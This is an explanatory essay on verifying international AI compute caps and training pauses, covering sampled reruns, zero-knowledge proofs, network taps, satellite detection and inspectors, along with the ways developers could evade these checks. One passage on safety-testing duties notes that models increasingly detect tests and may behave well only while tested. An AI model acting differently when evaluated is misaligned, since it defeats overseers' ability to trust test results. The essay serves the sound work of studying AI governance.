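To estimate how many operations a cluster performs, multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the running time. For 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, 30 days of training gives

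100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The same cluster would reach a cap of 10²⁵ in just under three days.

A developer could get round the cap by splitting a run. Ten runs of slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced, add up to almost 10²⁶. The cap therefore has to apply to the total operations across the whole chain of runs that produced a model. It is less clear what to count when a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers.

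Relabelling is harder to catch. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Generating those attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers. If this inference makes up 80% of a run of 10²⁶ operations and the developer doesn't count it as training, the developer reports only 2 × 10²⁵.

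A developer could also understate its utilisation. If it claims 30% when the true figure is 40%, about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations go unreported in a month, more than twice the cap.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with their estimate of the total the chips should have performed, based on measurements such as power use. But they first need to know how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem.

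### Rerunning a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method for checking declared training in 2023, in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (Chinchilla was a language model). In outline:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the code and regular copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes.
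4. The developer has to produce a training record that explains those hashes. The inspectors rerun short stretches of it to see whether they get the same weights.

Sampling works because a large run needs many chips. If a secret run uses 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud studied how a developer could prove which data it had trained a model on. One of their checks relies on memorisation. A model predicts text better just after training on it, so the check may expose a developer that lists data it never used. Scher (2026) says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this kind of check needs more research before inspectors could use it.

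Rerunning is difficult in practice because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary, so two honest runs may produce slightly different weights. Developers can keep the order the same, but this slows the computation. The slowdown was 1.6% to 8.2% in tests that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

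Their June 2026 paper combines Shavit's approach with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure, and then hashes of intermediate results during training. Separate devices record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor picks a step at random, and the developer reruns it and proves that the result matches the records, without revealing the model. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss the error about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

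The same system could enforce a compute cap. Each proof would add the step's operations to a running total, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total passed the cap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing proof methods would instead multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

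But the low figure is a projection for a system that nobody has built. The design doesn't yet cover three increasingly important parts of frontier AI development: reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. The designers list 13 open problems. One is finding a proof of the stage in which a model learns from its errors, and they say that failure there could force them to redesign the protocol.

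Sampling catches widespread cheating much more easily than a single false entry. If a tenth of a cluster's records are false, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a thousand is false, reaching the same chance takes about 3,200 checks, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Sampling suits a compute cap because a developer that hides a large run has to falsify many records.

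### What the latest proofs cost

Proving that a computer ran a model correctly takes much less computation than it used to, but proving training still takes far more than proving inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares recent systems, and two other papers from autumn 2026 report more results.

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Proving time or speed |
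|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| The main operations in a test on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| 5 of the 163 pieces of one inference | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds |
| Generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

The last row comes from a vendor, Attestable, which used a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. At the speed in that row, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 38 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier estimate, extrapolated from an older system, that proving an answer of the same length would take about 18 days for a 13-billion-parameter model.

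Proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. That figure comes from steps that adjusted only a small add-on to a finished model, each of which took 249 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving a million of them one after another would take nearly eight years. A frontier run can involve millions of far larger steps.

In the 70-billion-parameter result from *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the prover saves money by proving only some of the pieces. It always proves those that connect to the question and the answer, and chooses three of the other 161 at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching a 95% chance would take 160 independent audits of the same cheat.

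Auditors can save more time by accepting weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a lighter method with a full proof for a seven-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds. In the lighter method, the model's owner commits to a record of the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals small parts of it. This is faster because it replaces standard cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how easily different models can be told apart by their internal activity.

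A developer can also prove a property of the finished model without proving how it trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which an auditor chooses a measure, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training. This makes the method useful for checking a duty to test models, but it can't count the operations used to train them.

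### Watching wires, meters and people

A verifier could use network taps to check a data centre without access to the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator must send the original data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

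The taps would show whether undeclared results had left the building, but not whether the chips had computed them. Some information could also leak disguised as ordinary output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster could leak an entire model this way within days, so they want additional taps inside the cluster and more exact reruns.

Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher explained that large training runs need groups of chips to exchange updates constantly, while inference needs very little communication between groups. A tight limit on traffic between groups would therefore leave the chips usable for inference but inefficient for large training runs. The limit would work less well if researchers got better at training over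 slow connections.

Two governments could verify more in private if they jointly guarded a neutral data centre. Each would bring encrypted records there, and programs they had both agreed on would check the records and release only the findings. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a smaller version, in which they inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. That demonstration depended on secure hardware, which physical attacks can defeat.

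The methods differ greatly in what they reveal and how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | What it reveals | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and factory tracking | Where new chips go | Feasible now | Cooperation from chipmakers |
| Rerunning samples | Whether declared work matches the logs | Needs more testing | Slower training and a trusted cluster |
| Zero-knowledge training proofs | The same, plus a running total, with the model hidden | About 3 years, by its designers' estimate | 2–10% of the training budget |
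| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | A design | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |
| Power meters | How hard the chips are working | Meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished | Sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Resident inspectors | Whether chips are present and switched off | Feasible now | Staff and the risk of leaked secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false reports | Feasible now | Rewards and protection |

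On-site inspection has the longest record of any way to check compliance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Whistleblower programs cost little by comparison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher suggests adding asylum for informants and their families. How well this works depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it during a six-month pause, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 18% if ten people know.

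### Finding chips that nobody declared

Tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages most of them, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories need. Inspectors at those choke points could register each chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

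The chips already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large facilities.

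How easily satellites can find a data centre depends mainly on its cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the time each site would need to reach two possible caps, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
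| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |

Data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s. That figure rests on one study of satellite images, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could conceal 10,000 H100s and perhaps, with difficulty, 100,000.

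A stricter cap is harder to enforce. Breaking a cap of 10²⁵ operations within a month takes a site large enough to spot in satellite images, but breaking a cap of 10²⁴ in the same time takes only a tenth as many chips. A long pause also gives a small site more time to train a model. In six months, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024.

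*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The hardware limit is sensible if members obey it, but nobody has a reliable way to find every group that exceeds it.

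A pause among American companies would be easier to check than one between the United States and China. A company that hid 10,000 chips would have to deceive its auditors, its electricity supplier and many of its own staff, and a court could order it to open its records. A government can refuse to let foreign inspectors in and order its electricity suppliers to keep quiet.

### The warhead test

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads. It would let an inspector confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is genuine without seeing its design, which the owner must keep secret.

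The method compares the warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine, such as one the inspector chose at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through each object at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so an ordinary measurement would reveal the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count that complements the reading it should get.

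Suppose 700 neutrons should pass through a thin part of the warhead and 300 through a thick part. The owner preloads the detector behind the thin part with a count of 300 and the one behind the thick part with 700, so a genuine warhead brings both totals to 1,000. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through where only 300 should pass, that detector shows 1,200. For a genuine warhead, the inspector sees the same total at every detector, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

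The owner might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. A set loaded for a fake has a one-in-two chance of being used on the reference, where it would expose the fraud. After ten rounds, a cheating owner would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection. Researchers later tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

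The test is an encouraging precedent for checking secret computations, but it fits AI poorly in three ways:

- It checks whether two objects match. There is no reference for a compliant data centre, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.
- The neutrons pass through the warhead itself. A developer's logs are a description of what happened, so inspectors also need evidence that the description is true.
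- Dismantling a warhead removes it. Deleting a model proves little, because the developer may have kept a copy.

The warhead test doesn't find hidden warheads either. Arms-control treaties have dealt with that problem partly by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are much easier to see than a container of chips.

### Which pledges are checkable

| Pledge | Best available evidence | Main gap |
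|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | Inspectors confirm that chips are off or running only existing models | Hidden sites |
| A compute cap | Logs, meters and sampled reruns | Split or relabelled runs, and hidden sites |
| A safety-testing duty | Evaluators test the model directly, or the developer proves its score | Models that nobody declared, and tests that miss the danger |
| No capability research | Whistleblowers, interviews and code review | Small experiments |

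A complete halt to large training runs is the easiest of these pledges to check, because inspectors don't have to measure how much compute a run uses. If they can't tell what some of the chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off. A compute cap lets developers keep more of their business, but inspectors have to distinguish runs just under the cap from runs just over it, such as 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵.

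Under a safety-testing duty, evaluators know whether they received the model and ran the tests. It is harder for them to know whether the results predict how the model will behave outside the tests, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A proof of the score doesn't rule out that the model behaved well only for the test.

A halt to all capability research is the hardest to check. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites can't detect so few chips. Monitoring people is more promising, because probably only tens of thousands of researchers, or fewer, could advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its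 previous level.

Secret projects will be harder to detect once AI systems can do the research themselves. A project run by people has to recruit rare experts, any of whom might report it, but an automated one needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could screen what declared chips are used for, or allow them to run only approved models, but neither measure covers chips that inspectors haven't found.

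### Why a fixed cap weakens

A compute cap limits one input to AI progress. As algorithms and training data improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so a cap that rules out dangerous models this year may permit them later.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, after two years a cap of 10²⁵ operations per run would allow performance that had previously taken 8 × 10²⁵. To offer the same protection, the cap would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴.

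This also makes hidden sites harder to find. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today, it would need about 1,250 in two years, and a site with that many chips would be far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites will fail before tracking factories or monitoring declared chips does.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly reset the cap. If a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with fewer operations than before, the panel would lower the cap. The paper proposes a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The panel would need the power to change the cap without a new round of ratifications, as the European Commission can already do with the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

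A sealed pledge could include the adjustment from the start. For example, the developers could pledge to observe a cap that halves every eight months unless the panel decides otherwise. Without such a rule, each reduction would require a new agreement, and any party whose participation was essential could block it.

Nobody knows what level the cap should start at, either. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, of which one would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in seven hours and the highest in about nine and a half months. The developers could also pledge to stop capability research, to keep better algorithms from weakening the cap, but inspectors are less able to check that pledge than any other.

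### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree about whether governments could verify an agreement now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the strongest claim, that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. Koopmanschap and Barten also think current methods are enough to control declared chips, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort. They are much less confident about controlling hidden chips.

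Harack thinks existing secure hardware is probably good enough to begin checking commercial AI systems, but wouldn't trust it against a determined great power. A system that could protect state secrets would take a few more years. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

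Estimated development times for particular technologies also run to several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated one to four years for AI inspectors that could read confidential material and release only a harmless conclusion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version of their training proofs in about three years and specialised verification chips in six to ten.

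Much of this disagreement is about what kind of agreement to verify. People who are confident in verification propose intrusive methods, with inspectors stationed permanently beside the chips and switching off whatever they can't understand. The more cautious estimates are mostly for systems that would let companies continue working without revealing their secrets. Governments could probably check a short, crude halt at large declared sites with existing means. They can't yet check a precise compute cap without either seeing much confidential material or taking the developer's word for part of it.

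The confident view is weakest on hidden sites and research bans. Scher, who helped write the treaty proposal, said in the 2025 talk that the technology for checking what chips are doing was early-stage research and that verifying a research ban was one of the plan's weak points. No one has tested these methods together against a state that was trying to cheat.

Developers could test monitoring methods before any pause. Two developers could each let a joint team of inspectors monitor one of their clusters for a month while a separate group of engineers tried to hide a training run on it. If the inspectors missed a run of 10²⁴ operations on a cluster they knew about, the developers would have good reason not to rely on the same methods to check a six-month pause.
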